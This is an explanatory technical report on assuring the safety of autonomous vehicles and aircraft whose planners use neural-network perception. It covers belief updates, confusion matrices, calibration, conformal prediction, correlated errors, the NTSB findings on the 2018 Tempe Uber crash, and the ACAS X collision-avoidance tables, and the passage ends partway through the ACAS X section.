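# Safety assurance for autonomous systems that plan from neural-network perception

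## Perception, belief and control: the parts of the loop

In safety assurance for autonomous systems, engineers try to show, by argument and evidence, that a vehicle, aircraft or robot acting without a human operator is acceptably safe for a stated use. Many of these machines use a trained neural network to interpret camera and other sensor data, and choose their actions from its output. Engineers wrote older control software to a specification and could check the program against it, but a neural network learns its behaviour from examples, and no document lists the right output for every possible image. To address this, researchers have proposed mathematical models of the network that a computer can check, stated bounds on perception error, monitors that hand control to a simpler backup, and components that block dangerous actions.

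Private fleets of driverless taxis in China and the United States more than doubled in 2025, to 8,000 vehicles, according to International Energy Agency figures in The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*.

### Once round the loop

Modern autonomous vehicles usually divide the work among four functions, listed in *Towards Quantification of Assurance for Learning-enabled Components* (Asaadi, Denney and Pai, 2023). Perception turns sensor data into a model of the surroundings, localization places the vehicle within that model, planning picks a course of action, and control turns the plan into steering and thrust. The paper's example is an unmanned aircraft that taxis autonomously along a runway. A camera on the wing, pointed towards the nose, produces images of 360 by 200 pixels in three colour channels, or 216,000 numbers per image. A network with about 100 layers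 and more than two million adjustable parameters reduces each image to one number, the distance of the nose wheel from the centreline, which is negative to the left and positive to the right. Conventional software then works out the steering and thrust.

The aircraft moves, and the camera records a slightly different stretch of runway. This makes the system a closed loop, in which perception affects actions, actions change the world, and the sensor records the changed world. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) models a similar taxiing aircraft as four connected parts: sensor, perception, controller and dynamics (the aircraft's physical response to commands). The image depends on the aircraft's actual position and on surroundings it does not control, such as the light.

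In a closed loop, the effect of a perception error depends on whether it persists. If the network estimates in a single frame that the nose wheel is half a metre left of its true position, the controller steers slightly right, the next frame shows the true position, and little harm follows. The same error in every frame keeps the aircraft off the centreline for as long as it lasts. It may also bring the camera to viewpoints that were rare in training, where the network could perform even worse. A network's average accuracy on a fixed set of test images does not distinguish brief errors from persistent ones.

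The network in such a system is usually convolutional. A convolutional network slides many small grids of numbers, called filters, across the image. At each position, it multiplies the filter's numbers by the pixel values beneath them and adds up the results. One filter might give a high total at edges, where a dark area meets a light one. The next layer applies its own filters to these totals and responds to combinations of edges, and later layers respond to larger patterns such as wheels or painted lines. The last layer turns all this into a label or a measurement. A training program sets the numbers in the filters by running the network on many images with known correct answers, measuring the error on each and adjusting the numbers slightly to reduce it.

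No written rule defines what counts as a centreline or a pedestrian. Păsăreanu and colleagues give this lack of a formal specification as one of three reasons why perception networks are hard to analyse, along with their size and their sensitivity to small changes in the environment. Asaadi and colleagues add dataset shift, in which the machine operates in conditions that the training data did not represent. In this report, a learned perception component is any trained model used for perception.

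 The wider term in the literature is learning-enabled component.

### From single readings to a belief

A single image rarely gives an autonomous system enough information to determine its situation. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, begin with a robot in an office building, where sensor errors sometimes make a corridor look like a corner. If the robot reacts only to its latest reading, it does the same thing in every place that looks the same. To do better, it must remember its past actions and observations and choose actions while its location is still uncertain.

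The standard model for this problem is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. It has these parts:

- a set of states *s*, the ways the world might be
- a set of actions *a*
- a transition function *T*(*s*, *a*, *s′*), the probability that action *a* in state *s* leads to state *s′*
- a set of observations *o*, with an observation function *O*(*s′*, *a*, *o*), the probability of observation *o* when action *a* has led to state *s′*
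- a reward *R*(*s*, *a*) for taking action *a* in state *s*, negative where the action has a cost

"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. "Partially observable" means that the machine has access only to observations, not to the state itself. The goal is to find a policy, a rule for choosing actions, that maximizes the expected sum of rewards, usually with later rewards counting for less.

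Kaelbling and colleagues split the machine into a state estimator and a policy. The estimator maintains a belief state *b*, a probability distribution over the possible states of the world, and the policy maps that distribution to an action. After each action and observation the estimator computes a new belief *b′*:

*b′*(*s′*) = *O*(*s′*, *a*, *o*) × Σₛ *T*(*s*, *a*, *s′*) *b*(*s*) ÷ Pr(*o* | *a*, *b*)

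The calculation has two steps, which Gupta (2024) calls prediction and correction in the lecture slides *Autonomous Robotics*. Prediction is the sum over *s*, which applies the transition function to the old belief to give the probability of each state after the action but before any new observation. Correction uses Bayes' rule to multiply each predicted probability by the probability of the actual observation in that state, then divides by the sum of these products so that the new probabilities add up to one.

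An example from Kaelbling and colleagues shows both steps. Four squares lie in a row, and the third is the goal. The robot can recognise the goal, but the other three squares look identical. A move east succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise goes west; a robot that runs into the end of the row stays put. The robot starts with equal probability in each of the three ordinary squares and moves east. Prediction gives probabilities of 0.067, 0.3, 0.333 and 0.3 for the four squares. The robot does not observe the goal, so correction sets the third probability to zero and rescales the rest, giving 0.1, 0.45, 0 and 0.45. After it moves east again and still does not observe the goal, the belief is 0.1, 0.164, 0 and 0.736. The robot is now fairly sure that it is at the eastern end, although neither observation could distinguish that square from the other two ordinary squares.

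A properly computed belief contains everything in the history that bears on the present state, so the planner can discard the old observations. Computing it properly requires correct transition and observation functions, which this example stipulates. When a neural network supplies the observations, *O* becomes the probability of each network output given each true state. Engineers have to estimate this observation model from data.

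### A crossing, in numbers

In an example with invented figures, a vehicle approaches a pedestrian crossing that is either occupied or clear. Before the first camera frame arrives, the probability that the crossing is occupied is 0.01. A neural-network detector fires on 90% of frames that show an occupied crossing and on 5% of frames that show a clear one. The crossing's state stays the same while the vehicle approaches, so the prediction step leaves the probability unchanged.

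If the detector fires once, the new belief that the crossing is occupied is

(0.9 × 0.01) ÷ (0.9 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.99) = 0.009 ÷ 0.0585 ≈ 0.154.

If it stays silent for one frame, the belief is

(0.1 × 0.01) ÷ (0.1 × 0.01 + 0.95 × 0.99) = 0.001 ÷ 0.9415 ≈ 0.0011.

The belief is only 0.154, even though the detector catches nine occupied crossings in ten, because clear crossings outnumber occupied ones by 99 to 1 and most detections are false alarms.

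Driving into an occupied crossing carries a penalty of 1,000, a needless stop carries a penalty of 1, and the other two outcomes carry none. With belief *b* that the crossing is occupied, driving on has an expected penalty of 1,000*b* and stopping has an expected penalty of 1 − *b*. Stopping has the lower expected penalty whenever *b* exceeds 1/1,001, or about 0.001.

| Evidence so far | Belief that the crossing is occupied | Expected cost of driving on | Expected cost of stopping |
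|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.01 | 10 | 0.99 |
| One detection | 0.154 | 154 | 0.85 |
| One silent frame | 0.0011 | 1.06 | 0.999 |
| Two silent frames | 0.00011 | 0.11 | 1.00 |

In the third row, the vehicle should still stop, by a small margin, even though the detector has found nothing and the crossing is almost certainly clear. If the detector had missed 9% of occupied crossings instead of 10%, the belief would be 0.00096 and driving on would be right. Estimating a miss rate near 10% with a standard error of half a percentage point takes about 3,600 independent labelled frames of occupied crossings. The right action can therefore depend on a difference in the observation model that is too small for a modest test set to reveal.

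Taking a second look is often better than either driving on or stopping at once. After one frame with no detection, the vehicle could slow down, take another frame, and drive on only if that frame has no detection either. The expected cost of this plan is about 0.16, against 0.999 for stopping at once, so slowing down is worthwhile if it adds less than about 0.84. A POMDP planner finds such plans without a special rule for gathering information because, as Kaelbling and colleagues point out, the model does not distinguish between actions that change the world and actions that gather information. The saving assumes that the detector's errors in the two frames are independent. If the detector misses a pedestrian in dark clothing in the first frame, it will probably miss them in the second, and the belief of 0.00011 is then far too low.

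Pedestrians can also step onto a crossing that was clear. If a clear crossing becomes occupied with probability 0.001 between frames, the prediction step alone raises the belief that it is occupied back above the stopping threshold, however many earlier frames had no detection. The vehicle therefore has to keep observing the crossing, because earlier evidence becomes outdated.

### Estimates, confidences and end-to-end networks

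A state estimate is a single best guess, such as "clear" or "1.2 metres left of the centreline". The taxiing systems above pass such an estimate to their controllers, and this may be enough for small errors around a known line. At the crossing it fails badly. After one detection the most probable state is still "clear", at 0.846, so a planner that acts on the most probable state drives on at an expected cost of 154. Kaelbling and colleagues describe a robot that is nearly certain to be in the north-east corner of either the fourth floor or the seventh. Any single guess leaves out what matters most for the robot's next move, which is that it should find out which floor it is on.

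A belief and a network's confidence are easy to confuse because both are lists of probabilities. *Point-Based Value Iteration for POMDPs with Neural Perception Mechanisms* (Yan, Santos and colleagues, 2023) defines them separately. The classifier maps one input to a vector of confidences over classes. The belief is a distribution over states of the environment, which the system updates from its actions and observations. In this model, the decision-making part receives only the class with the highest confidence, without the confidence figure itself.

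The crossing example shows why the detector's confidence should not simply be copied into the belief. Suppose that half the frames in the detector's training set showed occupied crossings. A detection in such data is correct about 95% of the time (0.9 ÷ 0.95), so the network could reasonably assign it a confidence of 0.95. At a crossing that is occupied 1% of the time, the same detection warrants a belief of 0.154. The confidence may be well calibrated on data like the training set, meaning that it matches how often detections are correct, and still be about six times too high on the road. It also leaves out what previous frames showed.

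Some designs have no explicit belief. Asaadi and colleagues describe an end-to-end implementation, in which a single learned component maps sensor inputs, such as images, directly to low-level control outputs, such as steering commands. Such a network may well carry some internal equivalent of a belief, particularly if it has a memory of earlier frames. But its designers have not given that quantity a defined meaning, so an engineer cannot readily compare it with the true state of the crossing or set a threshold on it. In a modular system, engineers can measure and intervene at points between the camera and the wheels. However, someone has to choose the states and estimate the observation model, and a poor choice there is an error that an end-to-end design would not make in the same form. These differences do not show that end-to-end control is less safe, but they do mean that evidence about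 its safety has to come mostly from the behaviour of the whole machine.

### What safety assurance asks for

An assurance effort begins with hazards, the conditions that can lead to harm. A central hazard for the taxiing aircraft is a runway excursion, in which it veers off the paved surface or overshoots the end. A central hazard for the vehicle is entering an occupied crossing. Hazards belong to the whole system, so Asaadi and colleagues distinguish a network's error, the gap between its output and the correct one, from its failure, which might be an error beyond a specified bound. A large error may harm nobody if the taxiway is wide and empty.

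Next comes an acceptable rate. US aviation rules define theirs in terms of the life of a fleet: under the FAA's *14 C.F.R. § 25.4* (2024), an "extremely improbable" failure condition is one that nobody expects to occur during the total operational life of all airplanes of a given type. Guidance in the FAA's *AC 25.1309-1B* covers the calculation of an average probability per flight hour. The first global regulations for fully autonomous road vehicles, which a UN forum adopted in June 2026, use a human yardstick. As UN News (2026), in *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, reported, manufacturers must demonstrate that their system poses no unreasonable risk and performs at least as well as a competent human driver. (The start date is unclear: UN News expected the rules to enter into force in about a month, while an official quoted in The Korea Herald expected January 2027.)

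A planner that minimises expected cost does not necessarily meet any such target. A vehicle that takes two frames at each crossing and drives on only if neither contains a detection enters an occupied crossing about once in 10,000 crossings, even with independent errors. That policy is consistent with the costs in the example, but regulators would be unlikely to accept it. Raising the cost of a collision from 1,000 to 1,000,000 lowers the stopping threshold to about one in a million, and the vehicle then needs five frames without a detection before it drives on. The safety target has to come from outside the planner, and someone must check that the planner's costs are compatible with it.

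The last requirement is good grounds to believe that the system meets the rate. Asaadi and colleagues define assurance as justified confidence, which is more than a good record in tests. Păsăreanu and colleagues doubt that simulation alone can provide enough assurance for an aircraft. The UN rules take a similar approach. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), written before the rules were adopted, describes a safety case made of claims, arguments and supporting evidence instead of a fixed list of tests.

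Every such claim holds only under certain conditions. The operating domain, which the car industry calls the operational design domain, is the set of conditions the makers designed the system for; BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023) mentions limits on environment, geography, time of day and road characteristics. The University of York, in *Defining the operating environment*, asks developers to show that the vehicle operates safely inside those conditions, detects when they no longer hold, and then reaches a safe state or hands control back to a human driver. Detection is difficult because the same change that takes a vehicle outside its domain, such as fog, can also degrade its camera images. A vehicle that relies on its camera to detect fog may therefore miss both the fog and the crossing.

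## Turning a network's output into a belief

The correction step of the belief update requires the probability of the network's output in each possible state of the world. Most networks instead output a distance, a class label or a list of confidence scores, so an engineer has to decide how to convert these into that probability. The four usual ways to do this rest on different assumptions.

### A measurement with assumed noise

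The simplest conversion treats the network as an ordinary sensor. Its estimate *z* equals the true value *x*, such as the distance from a runway centreline, plus random noise with a standard deviation σ that engineers measure on test images:

*p*(*z* | *x*) = exp(−(*z* − *x*)² ÷ 2σ²) ÷ (σ√(2π))

If the belief before the reading is also a bell curve, with mean μ and standard deviation τ, the correction step reduces to the update rule of the Kalman filter, a standard method in control engineering:

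*K* = τ² ÷ (τ² + σ²)
new mean = μ + *K*(*z* − μ)
new variance = (1 − *K*)τ²

In an example with invented figures, the belief about a taxiing aircraft's position is centred on the centreline with a standard deviation of 0.5 metres, and σ is also 0.5 metres, so *K* is 0.5. A reading of 1 metre moves the mean to 0.5 metres and narrows the standard deviation to 0.35 metres. A reading of 5 metres moves the mean to 2.5 metres and narrows the standard deviation by the same amount, because the reading *z* does not appear in the formula for the variance. The second reading is seven standard deviations from the expected value, so something is almost certainly wrong, yet the belief still narrows. Many implementations reject such readings, but if the belief was wrong, they reject the readings that would have corrected it.

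A single σ also ignores differences between images. Asaadi and colleagues let the noise depend on the image instead. They fitted a Gaussian process, which predicts a value and its uncertainty from nearby known examples, to the errors of their taxiing network in a flight simulator. On new images from the same conditions as the fitting data, 68% of the errors fell within one predicted standard deviation and 91% within two. A bell curve would put 68% and 95% in those ranges, so errors beyond two standard deviations were nearly twice as common as the model implied. This matters because large errors are the ones that take an aircraft off the runway. Asaadi and colleagues also acknowledge that the error model uses features extracted by the network, so it cannot distinguish two very different images if the network extracts similar features from both.

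### A label and its confusion matrix

For a network that outputs a class, a table takes the place of the bell curve. Badithela, Wongpiromsarn and Murray (2021), in *Leveraging Classification Metrics for Quantitative System-Level Analysis with Temporal Logic Specifications*, define the confusion matrix *C* so that *C*(*i*, *j*) is the share of test images of true class *j* that the network labels *i*. In their example a car approaches a stretch of sidewalk that holds a pedestrian, some other object or nothing. The pedestrian column of the matrix lists how often the network labels real pedestrians "pedestrian", "object" or "empty". These are observation probabilities, so the matrix can serve directly as the observation model. If *b*⁻ is the belief after the prediction step, the belief after label *i* is

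*b′*(*j*) = *C*(*i*, *j*) *b*⁻(*j*) ÷ Σₖ *C*(*i*, *k*) *b*⁻(*k*)

The pedestrian-crossing detector, with its 90% detection rate and 5% false-alarm rate, is the two-class case. Badithela and colleagues use the matrix to calculate how often the whole system breaks its safety rules. Their controller takes every label as true and does not maintain a belief.

Some software scales the rows of the confusion matrix to add up to one instead of the columns. The diagonal entry for pedestrians then gives the share of "pedestrian" labels that were correct. That share depends on how many pedestrians the test set contained, so an engineer who uses it as an observation probability brings the test set's mix of classes into the belief.

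Entries of zero are also dangerous. If the network labelled none of 300 test pedestrians "empty", the measured entry is zero. A single "empty" label on the road then sets the probability of a pedestrian to zero, and no later detection can raise it unless the prediction step allows a new pedestrian to arrive. At 95% confidence, 300 tests without a miss are evidence only that the miss rate is below about 1%, so a small positive number is a better entry.

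The main weakness of the matrix is that it averages over conditions. Suppose the crossing detector misses 2% of occupied crossings by day and 18% by night, and the test set contains equal numbers of both. The matrix then has a miss rate of 10%, and one frame without a detection gives a belief of 0.0011 that the crossing is occupied. The correct figures are 0.0002 by day and 0.0019 by night. With a stopping threshold of 0.001, the car stops needlessly by day, and by night it underestimates the danger by almost half. Separate matrices for day and night would fix this error, but each added condition divides the test data into smaller groups. Nobody can build a separate matrix for a condition that the test data did not record.

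### Confidence scores

A label also throws information away, because a marginal detection and an obvious one receive the same weight. The confidence score keeps that difference, but the software cannot copy it into the belief, because it reflects how common each class was in the training data. Bayes' rule removes that influence and gives the probability of the image given the state:

*p*(*o* | *s*) ∝ *q*(*s* | *o*) ÷ π(*s*)

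Here *q* is the network's confidence in state *s* given image *o*, and π(*s*) is the share of the training data that showed state *s*. The sign ∝ means "proportional to". The omitted factor is the same for every state, so it cancels when the probabilities are rescaled to add up to one.

Suppose that half of the training images showed occupied crossings, and the network outputs 0.9 for "occupied". The odds in the score are 9 to 1 and the odds in the training data were 1 to 1, so the image is nine times as probable at an occupied crossing as at a clear one. This number is the likelihood ratio. On the road, where 1% of crossings are occupied, the odds before the image are 1 to 99. Multiplying them by 9 gives 9 to 99, which is a belief of 9 ÷ 108, or about 0.083. The same score of 0.9 would have meant something else if the training data had contained a different share of occupied crossings:

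| Share of occupied crossings in training | Likelihood ratio for a score of 0.9 | Belief on the road |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 9 | 0.083 |
| 10% | 81 | 0.45 |
| 1% | 891 | 0.9 |

Only in the last row, where the training data match the road, is the score already the right belief.

Copying 0.9 into the belief when it should be 0.083 makes a car too cautious. Counting the 1% prior twice is worse. Suppose 1% of crossings are occupied both in the network's training data and on the road, and an image has a likelihood ratio of 9. A well-calibrated network outputs 0.083, which already includes the prior. If the software treats this output as a likelihood and applies the prior again, the odds fall from 1:11 to 1:1,089. The belief is then about 0.0009, just below the stopping threshold, so the car drives over a crossing that has a one-in-twelve chance of being occupied.

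The conversion works only if the engineer knows the effective value of π and occupied crossings on the road look like those in the training data. The effective π changes whenever the training program repeats rare images or gives them extra weight. Dividing by π corrects for a road that has fewer pedestrians than the training data, but no reweighting of the classes will help if the road has pedestrians in rain and the training data showed them in sunshine.

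### How to measure calibration

The conversion also requires the score to be well calibrated in the first place: of all the frames to which the network assigns a confidence of 0.9, about 90% should be correct, and likewise for every other value. To check this, engineers sort labelled test frames into bins by confidence and compare the average confidence in each bin with the share of correct answers. A common summary is the expected calibration error, which averages the gaps and weights each bin *b* by its number of frames *n*:

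ECE = Σ (*n*_b ÷ *N*) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

If a network averages 0.95 confidence on 800 of 1,000 frames and classifies 90% of them correctly, and averages 0.6 confidence on the other 200 and classifies half correctly, it is overconfident in both groups. Its expected calibration error is the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group, weighted by the group's share of the frames, which gives 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.06. A standard correction is temperature scaling, which divides the network's raw outputs by a single number before turning them into probabilities. Engineers choose the number that best fits a separate set of labelled frames. Temperature scaling doesn't change which class is most probable.

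A low calibration error is only limited evidence that a network's probabilities are reliable enough for planning. A network that outputs 0.01 for every crossing is perfectly calibrated on a road where 1% of crossings are occupied, but it cannot distinguish occupied crossings from empty ones. Weighting the error by frames also hides rare failures. If one frame in a thousand shows a pedestrian to whom the network assigns almost no probability, that frame adds at most 0.001 to the total error. Yet the car's decision depends on whether the probability is above or below 0.001. Checking calibration near this threshold takes many thousands of frames, because only about one in 1,000 frames correctly scored 0.001 will show an occupied crossing.

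### Prediction sets

Conformal prediction does not need calibrated scores. It replaces the single answer with a prediction set, a set of candidate states that contains the true one with a chosen probability. The usual version, split conformal prediction, has four steps:

1. Train the network on one part of the labelled data, freeze it, and keep *k* other examples for calibration.
2. Give each calibration example a nonconformity score, which is higher the worse the network's output fits the true answer. A common choice is one minus the confidence in the true class.
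3. Sort the scores and take the *r*-th smallest as the cutoff, where *r* = ⌈(*k* + 1)(1 − δ)⌉, δ is the acceptable rate of misses and the brackets mean rounding up.
4. For a new image, include every state whose nonconformity score would be no higher than the cutoff.

With 99 calibration examples and δ = 0.05, *r* is 95. If the 95th smallest score is 0.92, the set includes every class with a confidence of at least 0.08. The set for an image contains only "clear" if the confidences are 0.97 for "clear" and 0.03 for "occupied", but it contains both classes if they are 0.9 and 0.1.

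The set contains the true state with probability at least 1 − δ. This is because the new example's score is equally likely to take any of the *k* + 1 places in the sorted order, so it lands at or below place *r* with probability at least *r* ÷ (*k* + 1). The coverage holds regardless of the network's quality, but a poor network's sets are so large that they rule out very little.

The argument depends on exchangeability, the assumption that every ordering of the calibration examples and the new example is equally probable. Independent draws from one unchanging distribution satisfy it. *Safety-critical Control Under Partial Observability* (Vahs, Verhagen and Tumova, 2026) states the result for that case and gives the minimum number of calibration examples as (1 − δ) ÷ δ, where δ is the miss rate. The minimum is 19 examples for 95% coverage, 999 for 99.9%, and 999,999 for a miss rate of one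 in a million. With fewer examples, the cutoff is infinite and every set contains every state.

Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, apply conformal prediction to a network that guides aircraft along taxiways. They permit an action only if it is acceptable in every state in the predicted set, so they do not need a belief. Using the set in a belief update would require the probability of that set given each state, which the coverage guarantee does not provide because it is an average over all states.

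In the crossing example, suppose the sets have 99% coverage, 80% of clear crossings produce the set {clear}, and the latest camera frame has produced that set. Since only 1% of crossings are occupied, the method could leave out the true state at every occupied crossing and still reach 99% coverage. The belief that the crossing is occupied could therefore be as high as 0.0125, up from 0.01 before the frame arrived. If the engineer instead calibrates on occupied crossings alone and obtains 99% coverage for those, the belief can be at most 0.00013. Coverage is 99% in both cases, but only the second supports a decision to drive on. Calibrating this way requires a sufficiently large collection of labelled occupied crossings, which are rare.

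Vahs and colleagues apply conformal prediction later, to the belief itself. Their robot represents its belief as a cloud of particles, each one a guess at the robot's position. After a measurement *z*, the software weights every particle *x* by *p*(*z* | *x*), draws a new cloud in proportion to the weights, and measures each particle's distance from the average position. In one example with 2,000 particles and a 95% target, the 1,901st smallest distance becomes the radius of a ball around the average, which should contain the robot with 95% probability. The proof assumes that the particles are independent samples from the true belief, which Vahs and colleagues note is strictly true only as the number of particles approaches infinity. It also assumes that the observation model, *p*(*z* | *x*), is correct. If a network supplied *z* and the engineer had this model wrong, the particles would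 gather around the wrong position and the ball would look just as convincing.

### When conditions change

Calibration and conformal coverage apply only to data similar to what the engineers measured. If a tenth of the frames on the road show fog, which was absent from the calibration data, and the rest are unchanged, the 95% coverage guarantee applies only to the other nine tenths. The set might miss the true state in every foggy frame, so the overall guarantee falls to 0.9 × 0.95, or 85.5%. Worse, the extra misses could all occur in the same hour.

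Asaadi and colleagues tested a change of this kind in their simulator. They trained the taxiing network on images from clear weather at noon and fitted the error model on clear and overcast noons. They then ran both in fog at noon and in clear weather at 6 p.m. The predicted standard deviations were noticeably larger in the new conditions, which is encouraging because the model should be less certain there. But the deviations may still have been too small, since Asaadi and colleagues don't report what share of the actual errors fell within the predicted range. They conclude that neither the network nor the error model can be trusted in these conditions. The larger deviations are useful as an alarm, which is the principle behind monitors that look for unfamiliar inputs, but they are much less useful as probabilities to put into a belief.

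Even in a run in clear weather at noon, the condition on which the network had trained, the predicted uncertainty was abnormally large for about the first 350 of some 1,200 samples. Some of the errors in those samples still fell outside two standard deviations. Asaadi and colleagues suspect that the data for fitting the error model included too few images like these. If so, "clear weather at noon" was too coarse a description of the conditions, even in a simulator where the researchers controlled the weather and time of day.

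Exchangeability can also fail in an unchanged environment. A controller influences which images the camera records next, and Scarbro and colleagues say that their safety guarantee would follow easily only if the calibration data came from the same distribution as the states the controlled aircraft visits. Collecting data in drives causes another problem, because frames from the same drive share the same weather, camera and street. For a question about a new drive, ten thousand calibration frames from twenty drives are closer to a sample of twenty than to one of ten thousand.

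### Three silent frames

The usual belief update assumes that, given the state, each observation's error is independent of earlier errors, so it multiplies in each new observation separately. At the crossing, each frame without a detection therefore multiplies the odds that the crossing is occupied by 0.1 ÷ 0.95, or about 0.105. Three such frames lower the belief from 0.01 to 0.000012, far below the stopping threshold, and the car drives on.

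If instead a single cause, such as the pedestrian's dark clothing, makes the detector miss the pedestrian in all three frames, and its output is just as consistent across frames at a clear crossing, the second and third frames add no information to the first. The belief stays near 0.0011, and the car should stop. The detector has the same error rates in both cases, so testing it on separate images cannot show which case applies.

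Real detectors probably fall in between. Suppose that a detector misses 5% of pedestrians throughout the approach and misses the others independently in about 5.3% of frames. The overall miss rate is still 10%. If false alarms are independent, the belief that a pedestrian is present is about 0.0006 after three frames without a detection, fifty times the figure from the usual update. More frames without a detection do not lower it, because nearly all of the remaining probability is for pedestrians the detector cannot see. A car that always drives on after three such frames would enter an occupied crossing about once in 2,000 crossings, compared with once in 100,000 if all misses were independent.

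The same thing happens to measurements. The average of *n* readings with standard deviation σ, in which every pair of errors has correlation ρ, has a standard deviation of

σ × √((1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) ÷ *n*)

If ten centreline readings each have a standard deviation of 0.5 metres, their average has a standard deviation of 0.16 metres when the errors are independent and 0.37 metres when the correlation between each pair of errors is 0.5. In the second case, a filter that assumes independence would underestimate the standard deviation by more than half.

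Methods often leave out the correlation between errors in successive frames. Badithela and colleagues calculate the probability of a sequence of events by multiplying the probabilities of its steps, all taken from the same confusion matrix, which treats the errors as independent. Asaadi and colleagues define a property they call stability, the drift in a network's estimates over a sequence of images, but for lack of space they do not measure it. Their simulated run at noon suggests correlation, because the trouble came in one block of about 350 samples rather than being scattered through the run. A single run cannot show how common such blocks are.

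Engineers can reduce the problem by testing whole approaches to a pedestrian instead of single frames, and counting how often the detector misses the pedestrian throughout. They can also add a variable such as "visible to this detector" to the state, so that the belief allows for a pedestrian the detector will never report. Either way, they need many separate encounters. Showing with 95% confidence that the detector misses fewer than one pedestrian in a thousand for a whole approach takes about 3,000 independent approaches without such a miss.

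### The crash in Tempe

On the night of March 18, 2018, an automated test car struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across N. Mill Avenue in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The car was a Volvo XC90 that Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had modified, and a human operator sat behind the wheel to supervise it. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) published a detailed reconstruction of what the software had recorded, including perception errors that lasted for several seconds. The car's radar first detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, but the system never classified her as a pedestrian.

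| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Static |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Static |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane to the left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and other | Alternating between static and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Static |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Static, partly in the car's lane |
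| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, on a collision course |

The wrong labels did less harm than what the software did each time the label changed. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* explains that the system normally predicted an object's path from its earlier positions and a typical goal for its class, such as following the lane for a vehicle. When the woman's label changed, the system stopped using her earlier positions and usually treated her as stationary. If the new label lasted long enough for some history to build up, the system predicted that she would travel along the lane, as a car or a cyclist would. Before the last 1.2 seconds, it never predicted that she would cross in front of the car.

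The system discarded the object's past positions when it changed the object's label. A joint belief over class and motion would have kept them. A new label would have shifted some probability from "vehicle" to "bicycle", and the measured positions, which showed something moving steadily across the road, would have counted as evidence under either label.

The software also assigned no goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk, so it could predict that one would cross the road only from observed movement, and only while it continuously classified the person as a pedestrian. This had much the same effect as a zero in a confusion matrix, because the software could not select the explanation that fitted the evidence. Yet Uber's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, and its operators told investigators that they occasionally met people crossing mid-block.

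Independence would have been a poor assumption here too. Excluding the second or so when the labels alternated, the timeline contains six separate labels, all wrong. If a system mislabelled pedestrians one time in ten and its errors were independent, six in a row would occur once in a million encounters. But a person pushing a bicycle across a dark road, seen from the same direction throughout, gives the system the same misleading evidence each time. This single case, investigated because somebody died, cannot show how often such runs of errors occur.

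An earlier prediction would have left room to stop. According to the NTSB, the car was about 243 feet (74 metres) from the point of impact 3.9 seconds before impact. At its speed of 44.8 mph, and within Uber's limits on automatic braking, the car would have needed roughly 42 metres to stop once braking began.

The system recognised the danger 1.2 seconds before impact, when avoiding the collision already required harder braking than those limits allowed. The design then held back braking for one second so that the system could check for a false alarm or the operator could take over, but nothing alerted the operator during that second. Afterwards, the software still calculated that it could not avoid the collision, and its design did not permit full braking merely to reduce the force of an impact. It sounded an alert and began a plan for a gradual slowdown 0.2 seconds before the car hit her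 at 39 mph.

The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road, not perception, as the probable cause. It found that she was distracted throughout the trip by her phone, on which she was streaming a television show. She spent 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads looking down towards the bottom of the centre console. The investigators concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or lessen the impact. They traced the contributing causes at Uber to an inadequate safety culture: weak risk assessment, little oversight of operators, and no adequate measures against the inattention that sets in when people supervise automation. They also listed the pedestrian's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

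The Volvo also had its own collision warning and automatic emergency braking, but these switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. The two sets of radars could interfere with each other, and the brakes had no rule for handling conflicting commands. In Volvo's simulations, which assumed ideal sensors, automatic braking avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

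After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its label changes, removed the one-second delay, and kept Volvo's emergency braking active. Uber told the NTSB that it had replayed the sensor data from the crash through a September 2018 version, which classified the woman correctly 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact and began braking more than 4 seconds before it. This is Uber's own result, and because that version also contained other changes, it is unclear how much of the improvement came from keeping the tracking history.

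## Planning with the network inside the decision model

A planner can allow for perception errors if its model of the world includes them. An algorithm then searches for the policy that does best in that model. Aircraft collision avoidance is a worked-out example, with observations from radio transponders and other conventional sensors. Researchers have since built models in which the observations come from a neural network.

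### A table of costs for aircraft

Large airliners carry the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which instructs pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. It extrapolates both flight paths in straight lines and assumes that the pilot responds after five seconds. *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2012) cites the 2002 collision over Überlingen, Germany, as a case where such assumptions failed. One pilot followed TCAS, while the other followed an air traffic controller's instruction to descend. TCAS would have prevented the collision if it had reversed its advice to the first pilot.

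ACAS X, the designated successor to TCAS, does most of its computation before the flight. The designers describe an encounter as a Markov decision process, which is a POMDP without the hidden state, with up to 10 million states for the positions and velocities of the aircraft. A near mid-air collision has a large penalty and an advisory to the pilot has a small one. Dynamic programming works backwards from the moment of possible collision. For each state and action, it adds the immediate penalty to the average penalty of the states that might follow. The computation took about ten minutes on a 2012 desktop computer and produced a table of about 300 megabytes. Holland, Kochenderfer and Olson (2013), in *Optimizing the Next Generation Collision Avoidance System*, describe the older TCAS logic as difficult to modify, whereas an update to ACAS X can simply replace the table.

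In flight, the system updates a belief over the state once a second, from new measurements and a model of the sensors' noise. The usual way to combine a belief *b* with a table of costs *J* is to average the costs of each action *a*:

cost(*a*) = Σₛ *b*(*s*) *J*(*s*, *a*)

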